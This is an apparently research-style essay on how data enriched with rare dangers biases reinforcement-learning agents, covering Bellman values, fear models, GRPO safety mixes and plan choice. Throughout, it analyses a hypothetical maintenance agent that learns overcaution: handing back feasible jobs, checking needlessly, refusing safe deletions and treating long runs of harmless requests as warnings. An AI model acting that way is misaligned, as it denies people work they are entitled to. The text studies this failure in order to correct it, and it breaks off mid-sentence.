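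$$d_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\mu(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) averages $d_t$, the distribution of states at step $t$, over all steps to get one state visitation distribution for the whole task. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies tasks without a fixed end, so it adds up the visits and gives later ones less weight. If the agent has a memory, the state $s$ must include the memory's contents.

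The maintenance agent's developer could change $d_1$ by starting more training jobs in danger. For example, half of the training jobs might begin with a live database in one of the folders, compared with 1% of real jobs. For any given policy, both dangerous and safe jobs then unfold as they would in real use, but their proportions are wrong. Dangerous jobs are 50 times too common and safe ones about half as common as they should be, both at step 1 and at step 150. If the developer picks the dangerous starts at random from real ones, dangerous jobs look the same in training as in use, so this is prior shift, the case that the classifier's formula covers.

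Raising the hazard rate during the job changes *P*, and the effects build up. Each danger may look realistic when it arises, but the circumstances around it differ from those in a real job. In a 200-step job with at least one danger, the first comes at step 97 on average at the real rate of 0.1% per step, and at step 20 at the training rate of 5%. If jobs continue after a danger, a training job contains ten dangers on average and a real job 0.2. The agent therefore learns mostly about dangers that come early or after other dangers, while most real dangers come alone and at any stage of the job.

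The developer could also build dangerous scenes by hand and place the agent directly in them, for example halfway through deleting a live database. HazardArena's generated runs are a version of this. Such visits don't follow the formula above, because no earlier steps lead to these scenes and the agent's own policy might never have reached them. Because the designer has to imagine the danger, a scene may contain clues that seldom accompany real danger, such as a folder with "production" in its name, and the collection may miss dangers that nobody thought of. Adjusting the base rate fixes neither problem. Scenes rebuilt from the logs of real incidents would be more realistic, provided the agent also gets the history that led up to them.

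### Late stages that training seldom reaches

If a danger destroys the database and ends the job, a job is still running after *t* steps only if no danger has arisen. At a hazard rate of *h* per step, the probability of this is $(1-h)^t$. At the real rate, 95% of 50-step jobs reach the end, compared with only 7.7% at the training rate.

| Steps completed | Real jobs still running | Training jobs still running | Ratio |
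|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 59.9% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 7.7% | 12 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.59% | 153 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 0.0035% | 23,400 |

Of 10,000 training jobs, about 59 get past step 100, and probably none finishes all 200 steps, although most real runs do. The ratio of how often real runs reach a step to how often training runs reach it grows by about 5% with each step, so the agent barely learns the later stages of the job.

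The enrichment even makes dangers rarer late in the job. From step 79 onwards, a training job is less likely than a real one to meet its first danger at any given step, because so few training jobs are still running. The developer can partly make up for this by running more jobs. Training jobs last 20 steps on average and real ones 181, so the same total number of steps allows nine times as many jobs. Even then, dangers after about step 120 are scarcer than they would be without enrichment.

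These figures assume that the agent cannot avoid any of the dangers. An agent that learned to avoid half of them would get past step 100 in 8% of its training jobs, so the shortage should ease as training goes on. The shortage is also less serious if the late steps resemble the early ones. The same network usually chooses the action at every step, so what it learns about deleting a folder at step 10 should still apply at step 150. The shortage matters most for work that comes only at the end, such as restarting the services that the agent stopped at the beginning.

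### Limited capacity and compounding errors

Training minimises the agent's average error, with each situation weighted by how often it comes up. If the network can represent the best action in every situation and has enough examples, the weights make no difference, because it can be right in one situation without being wrong in another. A network with limited capacity has to make some errors, and those in situations that training seldom reaches add least to the average. The learned policy may therefore depend on how often each situation comes up in training, even if the ideal policy is the same in training and in use.

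In the 200-step job, the second half accounts for 47.5% of steps in use but only 0.6% of steps in training. A network that made mistakes only in the second half, at one in ten steps, would have an error rate of 0.06% in training and almost 5% in use, even if its mistakes did not affect later steps.

Mistakes usually have consequences, because they lead the agent into situations it has seen even less of. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that for agents that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions, the bound on the agent's shortfall grows with the square of the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with an agent that can't recover from its first mistake. If the chance of a mistake is ε at each step, the first one comes at step *t* with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and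 the agent then gets every remaining step wrong too. With a horizon of 200 and a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each step, such an agent gets about 19 steps wrong per job on average, compared with 0.2 if it recovered after every mistake.

Spencer and colleagues describe a case from self-driving cars that resembles over-refusal. In recordings of human drivers, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A car trained on the recordings learns this pattern, so once it brakes by mistake, it is more likely to keep braking. A maintenance agent trained on many real emergencies, in which one pause properly follows another, might similarly pause once without need and then keep pausing until it has abandoned the job.

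Later work has shown that, under some conditions, the shortfall need not grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that copying an expert needs no more recordings for long tasks than for short ones if the policy class can represent the expert, all steps share one set of parameters, the total reward stays within a fixed range and the training loss is logarithmic. When they trained imitators for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with task length. Spencer and colleagues had also found that simple copying did very well on the standard benchmarks, and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in practice.

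The important condition seems to be that the policy class can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when this condition fails, both for imitation and for language models that predict text one piece at a time. With any training objective that sums losses over steps, the learned model's squared error can exceed that of the best model in the class by a factor that grows in proportion to sequence length. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the known method for extracting that information is impractical. For one simple class of models, the researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

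These results assume that the agent is trained and used in the same environment, and a raised hazard rate breaks that assumption. Even in the favourable case of Foster and colleagues, the developer can infer little from a guarantee about training jobs about late steps that almost no training job contains. Spencer and colleagues show that if the agent in use visits no situation more than *C* times as often as the training data do, the bound on the loss from its mistakes grows with *C* times the horizon instead of the horizon squared. But late in the maintenance job that ratio is in the thousands, far above the horizon of 200, so the new bound is no better than the old one. The new bound might be better later in training or in a shorter job.

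### A base rate that depends on the policy

Prior correction needs a deployment base rate to correct towards. For an agent, the overall rate of danger per step is

$$\text{rate}(\mu)=\sum_{s,a} d^{\mu}(s)\,\mu(a\mid s)\,P(\text{danger}\mid s,a)$$

where $d^{\mu}$ is the visitation distribution of policy μ. The policy affects both where the agent goes and what it does there. Suppose that deleting a folder without checking it destroys live data 0.5% of the time, and that a check reduces the risk to 0.05%. An agent that checks nine folders in ten then has a danger rate of 0.095% per deletion, and an agent that checks one in ten has a rate of 0.455%. A developer who measures the rate with one agent can't safely use it to correct the other. The correction also changes the policy. If an agent becomes less fearful and so checks less often, the measured rate is already out of date.

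Each action in each situation still carries the same risk for both agents. If the developer knew all of these risks, the policy's influence on the overall rate would not prevent the correction. But the developer would then have to correct a large table of transition probabilities, and the classifier's formula was appealing because it needed only one number.

Even those risks can change if the environment reacts to the agent. Colleagues who learn that the agent checks every folder may stop labelling the live ones, which makes an unchecked deletion more dangerous. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. In its example, a bank judges a borrower to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory replaces the fixed data distribution with a map from each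 model to the distribution that results from using it. So a classifier's base rate can also depend on its policy, if people act on its predictions.

Developers usually respond to changing data by repeatedly retraining on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a stable model if the loss curves sharply enough around its minimum, its gradient varies smoothly with the data, and a small change in the model changes the data only a little. Each round then reduces the distance to the stable model by at least a constant factor. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the developer retrains the maintenance agent each month on the latest danger rate, and the agent checks folders only if that rate is above 0.2%. An agent that never checks produces a rate of 0.5%, so its successor checks everything. That lowers the rate to 0.05%, so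 the next agent stops checking, and the cycle repeats. The loss functions of deep networks don't generally have the required curvature, so the theorem is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for guaranteeing that retraining will settle for real agents.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. It is the best response to the data it produces, but another model might produce better data. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never provide evidence against the model.

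Mandal and colleagues extended the theory to agents whose policies can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. They show that a stable policy may not be the best one, using a choice between two actions, *a* and *b*. If the agent chooses *a* with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for *a* and 1/2 + εθ for *b*, for some small positive ε. Once the agent always chooses *b*, both actions have a reward of 1/2, so it has no reason to change. But an agent that chose *a* a quarter of the time would get an average reward of 1/2 + ε/8, because occasionally choosing *a* raises the reward for *b*. Checks on a server could work like this. Each check looks like a wasted step when the developer judges it alone, but checking regularly makes all the other steps safer.

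Retraining is also harder for an agent than for a classifier. Mandal and colleagues point out that a developer can see the changed environment only through the policy now running in it, so their finite-data guarantee requires that policy to cover the relevant situations well enough. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods all aimed for a stable policy, and looks for ways to reach the best one instead.

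### Fears that the agent never tests

An agent that overestimates a danger will avoid it, so it will not discover its mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. People and organisations repeat what has gone well, so they seldom retry an option that at first looks worse than it is, but they try an option that looks better than it is often enough to discover the error.

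An agent can remain too pessimistic about an option even if it doesn't avoid it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considered a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The true average is zero, with a standard deviation of one. Across many such learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative. A poor start affects the final average more than a good one because fewer later results dilute it. If the first two tries average −1, the expected final average is −0.67, whereas a start of +1 falls to 0.17. The bias disappears with enough further tries, so it lasts only if the learner stops or nearly stops trying the option.

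Enrichment gives the maintenance agent a poor start of this kind. If the agent estimates that deleting a certain type of folder carries a 20% risk when the real risk is 0.5%, it skips every such folder, because its rewards favour deletion only when the risk is below 1 in 101. Just 20 deletions would nearly settle which figure is right, since the chance that all of them go well is about 1% if the risk is 20%, and 90% if it is 0.5%. But the agent doesn't try them, because it expects each deletion to lose 19 points, when each would actually gain half a point on average. After skipping 10,000 folders, it has no more evidence about the risk of deleting one than it had at the start.

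Better reasoning about evidence doesn't by itself solve this. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples, are right on average, although most of them still end up too pessimistic. But that result depends on the learner's prior matching how the options actually vary, and an agent from an enriched training set starts with a prior that is too pessimistic.

Many agents don't learn after deployment, so the effect works through the developer, who trains the next version on records of their work. If an agent skips the folders, its records contain no deletions to learn from. The developer could safely force deletions in a simulator, but the simulator runs at the training hazard rate and would reinforce the fear. In real use the rate is right, but a mistake destroys a database. Denrell and March described a similar trade-off for organisations, in which slower or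 less precise learning protects good options from early rejection but prolongs the use of bad ones. Since the loss from a destroyed database is 100 times the gain from doing a chore, a developer might reasonably leave some excessive fears alone.

A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast, so one trained on too many wet days will soon have a record of false alarms from which to work out the correction. With many classifiers, however, someone acts on the output, and that action determines whether the true answer ever becomes known. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Pacchiano (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, warns that the bank's model can keep wrongly rejecting applicants because the bank never sees the outcomes that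 would correct those errors. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same obstacle in testing new systems for courts and hospitals, where the available data come from the decisions that the new system is supposed to improve.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on accepted cases can go badly wrong even when the model has no effect on the applicants. In their example, every applicant for a bank loan would repay. Nine in ten belong to one group and the rest to another. The model has a single parameter, θ, which raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's by the same amount. If the bank could observe every applicant's outcome, the best θ would be zero, which treats both groups the same. But if the bank starts with any positive θ, it accepts only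 the small group and sees all of them repay. Retraining then raises θ to its maximum, which gives the large group the lowest possible score even though the bank has never seen any of them default.

Their remedy is to include the rejected cases in training and assume the worst outcome consistent with known limits on the repayment rate. This keeps each retrained model within a bounded distance of the one that full information would have produced, and the distance shrinks as the limits get tighter. In simulated lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. To apply it to a rare danger, the developer would first need good limits on the risk of the actions the agent refuses, and would have to get them from a source other than the agent's own records.

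Refusing can also limit the agent's learning more than the bank's. The bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, but the next applicant still comes in. If the maintenance agent refuses to delete a folder, it may never reach the installation that needed the space or the restart that follows, in which case it learns nothing about those steps either.

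## Value estimates and multi-step plans

An agent has to judge an action partly by what it makes possible later. Deleting a folder, for example, may be valuable mainly because it frees the space for an installation. Value estimates account for this by calculating the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. If the agent learns its values at the wrong hazard rate, the error therefore enters the estimate once for every remaining step.

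### An inflated rate in the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation relates the value of one situation to the values of the next. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, split it into two parts for environments where something rare and serious can happen whatever the agent does. Let *h* again be the hazard rate. For a fixed policy, and without discounting later rewards,

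$$V(s)=(1-h)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[r+V(s')\big]+h\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{danger}}\big[r+V(s')\big]$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s′* is the next situation, and each 𝔼 is an average over what can happen next. The hazard rate multiplies *V*(*s′*), which contains the hazard rate again, and so on to the end of the job.

Suppose the maintenance agent earns 1 for finishing a job, 0 if a hazard strikes first, and 0.5 for handing the job back to a person, which it can do at any time. It gets no warning of a hazard. (Language-model agents can have a similar option. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) studies agents that can quit a task, and scores each whole trajectory for both safety and helpfulness.) If the agent carries on to the end with *n* steps left, the equation becomes

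$$V_n=(1-h)\,V_{n-1}+h\times 0,\qquad V_0=1$$

and so *V<sub>n</sub>* = (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The agent should carry on as long as this is above 0.5. At the real hazard rate of 0.1%, that is true of any job of up to 692 steps. At the training rate of 5%, it is true only up to 13 steps, so the enriched agent hands back everything longer.

| Steps left | Value at the real rate | Value at the training rate | Error |
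|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.599 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.951 | 0.077 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.819 | 0.00004 | 0.82 |

The error peaks at 0.91 with 78 steps left and is smaller for longer jobs, because their real value also falls. A large error does not always change the decision. With ten steps left, the enriched agent undervalues the job by 0.39 but still correctly continues. With 50 steps left, it gives up a job worth 0.95 to collect 0.5. No single constant can correct these values, because the error depends on how many steps remain.

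The values in the table are for an agent that, once it carries on, does so to the end. Q-learning, a standard method, instead estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent chooses well afterwards. At the training rate, the best way to carry on with a job of 15 or more steps is to take one step and then hand it back. This is worth 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, so the learned value of carrying on is 0.025 below that of handing back, however long the job. At the real rate, carrying on is better by 0.45 with 50 steps left and by 0.32 with 200. The learned gap is the same in both cases, so it doesn't indicate how large the agent's mistake is.

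More training doesn't remove the bias that replay can introduce into value estimates, as Szlak and Shamir (2021) proved in *Replay For Safety*. They studied Q-learning with experience replay, in which the agent learns partly from new experience and partly from stored memories. If the probabilities of replaying each memory settle and the agent keeps trying every action, its estimates converge to the correct values for an altered environment, where each outcome's frequency is a blend of its real frequency and its frequency among the replayed memories. So an agent that replays its disasters more often than they happen will learn the correct values for an environment where disasters are more common. The proof covers only agents that store a separate estimate for every situation and action, not the neural networks that most current agents use, but nothing about a network would obviously remove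 the bias.

The same formulas show that value estimates stay correct if the developer replays some situations more often but keeps the outcomes of each action in their natural proportions. The bias comes from selecting by outcome. Selecting dangerous situations has the same effect when the danger is hidden. If a dangerous folder and a safe one look alike to the agent, it treats them as one situation, and the developer has chosen how often that situation ends badly in the replayed data.

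Frank and colleagues deliberately raised the hazard rate because rare events at their natural rate give slow and noisy estimates. In their simulation of a telecommunications network, each link naturally fails about once in four years. For training, their algorithm eventually raised this to about once every 54 days, or 27 times as often. They weighted each update so that the learned values would still reflect the natural rate. Without the weights, the values would reflect the raised rate, and a planner using them would presumably pay for far too many spare links.

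### How far to trust a constant hazard rate

The figures of 13 and 692 steps assume that every step carries the same risk. Ord (2025) examined a similar assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using data from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fitted the agents' success rates roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more free parameter. The failures were the agents' own mistakes rather than outside dangers, but the arithmetic is the same. Under a constant rate, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

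The hand-back limits are half-lives too, because the reward for handing back is half the reward for finishing. By Ord's rule, the task length for a success probability *p* is ln *p*/ln *q* times the length for a probability *q*. If handing back earned 0.8 of the reward for finishing, both limits would shrink to about a third of their length: 4 steps at the training rate and 223 at the real rate. The enriched agent's limit is about a fiftieth of the correct one whatever the reward for handing back.

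Later analyses, including one by Ord himself in 2026, concluded that agents' hazard rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow from the success curves. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, agents fail early on the tasks with high rates, which leaves mostly easier tasks, so the average rate falls although no individual rate does. Running each task several times can help separate the two explanations, if the runs are independent and some further assumptions hold. On an earlier release of METR's data, this test gave evidence against constant or falling hazards for the five frontier models. On a later release, the result depended on how the human working times had been obtained. Zhao adds that a rising hazard is still not the only possible explanation, because human working time may be only a loose measure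 of a task's difficulty.

Variation between jobs also affects values, so correcting the average hazard rate is not always enough to get long-horizon values right, even in use. Suppose half of real jobs carry no hazard and the other half carry 0.2% per step, and the agent can't tell which kind it has. The average rate at the start is still 0.1%, but carrying on to the end is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.998<sup>*n*</sup>, which is above 0.5 for a job of any length. A developer who knew only the average rate would set a limit of 692 steps when there should be none.

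### Danger models inside value learning

Many safety methods train a separate model to recognise danger and let its output influence the agent's value estimates or actions. These models are often classifiers trained on rebalanced data, which prior correction was designed to handle. Unless the classifier is corrected before value learning starts, its bias becomes part of every value estimate the agent learns.

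Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, proposed an early and clear example. They noticed that a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by Q-learning, kept returning to catastrophes it had already learned to avoid. Once the agent avoided them, they vanished from its recent experience, and the network forgot that they were bad. The remedy was a second network, the fear model *F*, which estimates the probability that a situation will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent then learns towards the target

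$$r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

To train the fear model, the researchers stored the last few states before each catastrophe separately from other states and drew half of every training batch from each store. The model therefore learned a base rate of 50% for danger states, however rare they were in the agent's experience. If danger states make up 1% of the states the agent visits, a state that offers no evidence either way gets a score of 0.5 instead of 0.01. The gap widens as the agent improves, because the real share of danger states falls while their share of each batch stays at 50%.

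A penalty of this kind adds up over a job. Suppose the maintenance agent's developer trains it in a simulator without hazards and subtracts the classifier's probability of a hazard, *F*, at each step, with λ equal to 1. A job of *n* steps is then worth 1 − *nF*. With the real rate of 0.001, the estimate for a 50-step job is 0.95, which is almost exactly right. With the training rate of 0.05, it is −1.5, although the lowest possible payoff is 0. The agent now hands back any job of more than ten steps, when by this calculation it should accept jobs of up to 500. If the classifier had learned from batches split evenly between hazards and non-hazards and had no useful evidence, the penalty would be 0.5 per step, and the agent would hand back every job of more than one step.

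Even an accurate fear model can penalise the same danger several times. A model that predicts catastrophes up to five steps ahead raises the penalty at each of the five steps before one. A smaller λ can offset this repetition, and to some extent the inflated base rate, but it also weakens the penalty for states that the model correctly classifies as dangerous.

Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then training with the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. For an ε of 1% and the λ of 0.5 that they used on Atari games, the loss is at most 0.005. They also proved that the loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as its training data grow. But the proof bounds the model's errors over the states that the policy visits, as though the training examples came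 from those states in their natural proportions, and the half-and-half batches change those proportions. This makes little difference if danger is always easy to recognize, because a good classifier will output values close to 0 or 1 at any base rate. The guarantee is weakest for ambiguous states, where the base rate matters most.

The penalty worked well in the experiments. On a toy problem in which the agent earns more reward the higher it climbs a hill but dies if it goes over the edge, the ordinary network kept dying, while every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, the fear agents earned more and died less often. In Seaquest, they earned more but died about as often. In Freeway, they learned to play, while the ordinary network never scored within the time allowed. These experiments used small networks on simple games and didn't test for excessive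 caution in harmless situations, but they suggest that some inflation of the fear model's scores can be useful during training. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the successful runs were those in which the fear model often gave mildly dangerous states scores between 0.1 and 0.5, early enough for the agent to correct itself. If 1% of visited states were dangerous, those scores would correspond to true probabilities of about 0.1% to 1%, and a penalty based on those probabilities might have been too small to teach the agent much.

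### Risk estimates that look further ahead

A danger model can also learn the risk over many future steps. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* that the probability of a rare event before an episode ends is itself a value. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the event and 0 for everything else, its expected total reward is that probability. The risk estimate therefore has its own Bellman equation, and an inflated hazard rate distorts it just as it distorts the value of finishing. For the maintenance agent, the chance of a hazard within 25 steps is 2.5% at the real rate and 72% at the training rate.

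*Recovery RL* (2020) trains robots with a risk estimate of this kind:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here *c* is 1 if the robot has broken a safety constraint and 0 otherwise, *a′* is the next action, and γ is a discount that gives later violations less weight. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to safety. The researchers gathered examples of danger for the navigation tasks by placing the agent in various parts of the environment and directing it towards the nearest obstacle. The method did much worse without this pretraining, but freezing the estimate and the recovery policy afterwards did comparatively little harm.

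Steering towards obstacles heavily enriches the data with approaches to them, but it needn't bias this estimate much, because physics still determines what happens after each movement and the robot can observe its position. In Szlak and Shamir's terms, the researchers selected situations but not outcomes. A classifier trained on the same data to predict collisions from position alone could go wrong, because its examples would come from an agent that was trying to collide. The Bellman estimate avoids this by using the action that the robot's own policy would take next.

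A more recent robot system does rebalance by outcome. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright over the next stretch of steps. They stored safe and unsafe examples separately so the network would not forget failures as the robot improved, and drew only 20% of each batch from the safe store. If 1% of the states in use were unsafe, this mix would inflate the odds of danger nearly 400-fold, though the method reduces this effect somewhat by giving less weight to failures further in the future.

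The network's output feeds a filter that adjusts any action that would lower predicted safety too quickly towards a set margin. If the network's log-odds of safety were too low by the same amount everywhere, the filter would act as if the developer had chosen a larger margin. The results fit a cautious model. On flat ground with unexpected pushes, the network missed fewer falls than an earlier predictor (8.0% against 16.8%) but raised more false alarms (7.4% against 1.6%). However, the researchers also deliberately made it cautious by training five networks and relying on those that predicted lower safety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the batches.

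Ju and colleagues also found that looking 50 steps ahead gave over-cautious estimates and lower rewards than looking 25 steps ahead. They attribute this to training, since predictions further ahead have noisier labels and more readily overfit the training conditions. The sampling ratio fixed the share of unsafe examples in the batches, so that share would be the same at both horizons. The batches therefore can't explain the difference through an inflated hazard rate that accumulated over the longer horizon.

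*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains a model to overestimate the probability of failure, so that the agent explores carefully while it is still learning. The developer chooses the size of the overestimate. With enrichment, its size depends on how many dangerous examples the developer happened to include, and the overestimate stays in the model after deployment unless someone removes it.

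### Training without a value function

Some training methods never estimate values and instead make the actions from better-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO, for example, compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An agent trained this way may appear to have no value estimates that a wrong hazard rate could distort.

The hazard rate in training affects the agent's policy through the scores. On 50-step jobs at that rate, an attempt that carries on to the end gets a score of 1 in 7.7% of cases and 0 in the rest, while handing the job back always gets 0.5. Training therefore makes handing back more and more likely. In real use, carrying on would have scored 0.95 on average, but the agent has learned to hand the job back. The network need not contain a number that represents the hazard rate or the value of the job.

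The same thing happens with a single decision. If a share *b* of the folders that look a certain way are live, and the policy deletes such folders with probability *p*, the average score under the earlier stakes for deletions is *p*(1 − 101*b*). Training therefore raises *p* if *b* is below 1 in 101 and lowers it if *b* is above that. If enrichment lifts the share from 0.5% to 20%, training discourages a deletion that it would have encouraged at the real rate.

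The frequencies would matter much less if the agent could see the danger before deciding. The condition Jiang and colleagues derived concerns which policy earns the most reward, so it applies whether or not the training method estimates values.

This could apply to the mixes that developers use to train language-model agents. *RUBAS* (2026) used GRPO, with eight attempts per prompt, on 2,000 harmful cases, 235 sensitive ones and 118 benign ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Both included the harmless tasks to discourage over-refusal, and the ratio should do little damage when a request is plainly harmful or plainly benign. For a request that could be either, the RUBAS mix sets the prior odds of harm at 17 to 1. If one real request in 1,000 were harmful, that would inflate the odds about 17,000-fold, and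 the Beam mix about 5,000-fold. Ordinary tasks elsewhere in a model's training may dilute the effect. GRPO also usually divides the scores by their spread within each group of attempts, which reduces the influence of the stakes but doesn't change the frequencies of harmful and harmless tasks.

In the Beam data, every task with several turns contains at least one harmful turn. If a five-turn conversation had exactly one, placed at random, the chance that the next turn is harmful would be 20% at the start, 50% after three harmless turns, and 100% after four. An agent could learn from such data to treat a long run of harmless requests as a warning, although in real use it is more likely a sign of an innocent user.

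### Plans with many small risks

Overestimating danger can also lead an agent to choose the more dangerous of two plans. Suppose the maintenance agent has to clear an old storage volume. Plan A is a single command that wipes the volume, with a 20% chance of destroying something live. Plan B moves and deletes the contents in 60 small steps, each with an independent risk of 0.1%. The chance that something goes wrong under plan B is 1 − 0.999<sup>60</sup>, or 5.8%, so plan B is much safer.

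Enrichment from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the odds of danger by 52.6. If the agent's estimated odds for every step are inflated by that factor, plan A's estimated risk rises to 92.9%. The estimated risk of each step of plan B rises to 5%, and that of the whole plan to 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or 95.4%. Plan A now looks slightly safer than plan B, but an agent that picks it takes on more than three times plan B's real risk.

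| How the agent estimates risk | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Real rates | 20% | 5.8% |
| Training rates | 92.9% | 95.4% |
| Training rates, then one correction to each plan's total | 20% | 28% |
| Correction to each step, then combined | 20% | 5.8% |

Dividing each plan's total odds by 52.6, as one would for a classifier, gets plan A right but leaves plan B at 28%. No other correction that preserves the order of the totals would rank the plans any better, because plan B's estimate starts higher and would stay higher. The agent has to correct the risk of each step before combining the steps.

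The ranking reverses because the training rate inflates small risks by a larger factor than large ones. Plan A's probability rises less than fivefold from 20%, since it can't exceed 100%, whereas the risk of each step in plan B rises 50-fold. With these rates, any plan of between 52 and 223 small steps is actually safer than plan A but looks more dangerous at the training rate. The ranking doesn't change for shorter plans, which are safer than plan A, or for longer ones, which are more dangerous.

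The steps must also carry separate risks, so that danger can arise at any step instead of being present from the start. If all 60 steps of plan B depended on one hidden fact, such as whether the volume held a live database, its 5.8% risk would be a single probability, and enrichment would inflate it only once, to 76%. Plan B would still look safer than plan A, and correcting each plan's total once would give the right answer.

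If the agent could also hand the job back for 0.5, the reversal would do no direct harm. At the training rate, the agent would estimate both plans at less than 0.08, so it would hand the job back and needlessly refuse a plan with a 94% chance of success. The reversal is more dangerous when the agent has to act, or when its instructions discourage it from giving up.

Szlak and Shamir's experiments show a distortion in the other direction. In one grid world, risky moves gained 100 points with probability 0.6 and lost 100 with probability 0.4, for an average gain of 20, while ordinary moves lost 1 point. Ordinary Q-learning took the short route through the risky moves. An agent that replayed bad outcomes more often took the longer route, because a risky move looks worse than an ordinary one once the apparent chance of a loss exceeds 50.5%. In a second grid world, the same bias kept the agent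 further from the edge of a cliff. The researchers wanted this caution and accepted a slightly lower average reward for it.

Their replay scheme concentrated on the moves with the most variable rewards and left ordinary moves almost untouched, so a detour of ordinary moves still looked safe. If a developer instead raises the hazard rate at every step, each extra step of a detour looks dangerous too. Whether an enriched agent takes long detours or reckless shortcuts therefore depends on which steps the enrichment affected. A developer who measured only the agent's average estimate of danger could not predict which it would take.

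### Checks at every step

Agents can often reduce a risk by checking before they act. Suppose each check lowers the agent's reward by 0.01 and always reveals a hazard in time to avoid it, while each hazard the agent fails to avoid lowers the reward by 1 and the job then continues. A check is worthwhile if the probability of a hazard at that step is above 1%. An agent that assumes the training rate of 5% therefore checks at all 60 steps of plan B, which lowers its reward by 0.60. At the real rate of 0.1%, those checks prevent an expected loss of only 0.06, so an agent that used the real rate would not check at all.

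In training, the checks would have seemed well worth making. They would have found a hazard about once in every 20 steps and prevented an expected loss of 3 points per job, five times the points lost by making them. Even a less reliable check would have seemed worthwhile if it caught more than one hazard in five.

If the agent has some evidence about each step, it will check some steps and skip others, but its threshold for checking will be too low. The enriched agent checks any step whose real risk is above about 1 in 5,200, which is the odds at 1% divided by 52.6. Checks on steps with real risks between 1 in 5,200 and 1 in 100 aren't worth making.

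The amount of wasted checking depends on how much harm a hazard would do. If the penalty were 100, as it is for a destroyed database in the earlier examples, a check would be worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 10,000. The agent should then check every step at both the real rate of 0.1% and the training rate, so enrichment would not change its behaviour. Excessive checking is therefore most likely on steps where a mistake would be a nuisance but not a disaster, and most steps in routine maintenance are probably of this kind.

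## When a fixed offset on the agent's outputs is enough

A developer whose agent checks too often and hands back too many jobs could try adding a constant to the agent's score for "continue", without retraining the policy. Prior correction for a classifier is just this kind of constant offset. For an agent, the offset is enough only if one constant per action, the same in every situation, can turn the policy learned at the training hazard rate into the best policy for the real rate.

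### The correction as a difference between two value functions

An agent can choose each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*)/τ), where *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the value of action *a* in situation *s* and τ is a temperature. At lower temperatures, the agent more reliably picks the action with the highest value. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) calls this way of choosing actions a Boltzmann policy. It is the best policy when the developer rewards the agent both for doing the task and for keeping some randomness, in which case *Q* includes both rewards.

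The score for each action is *Q*/τ, so the developer can turn the enriched policy into the best one for real use by adding

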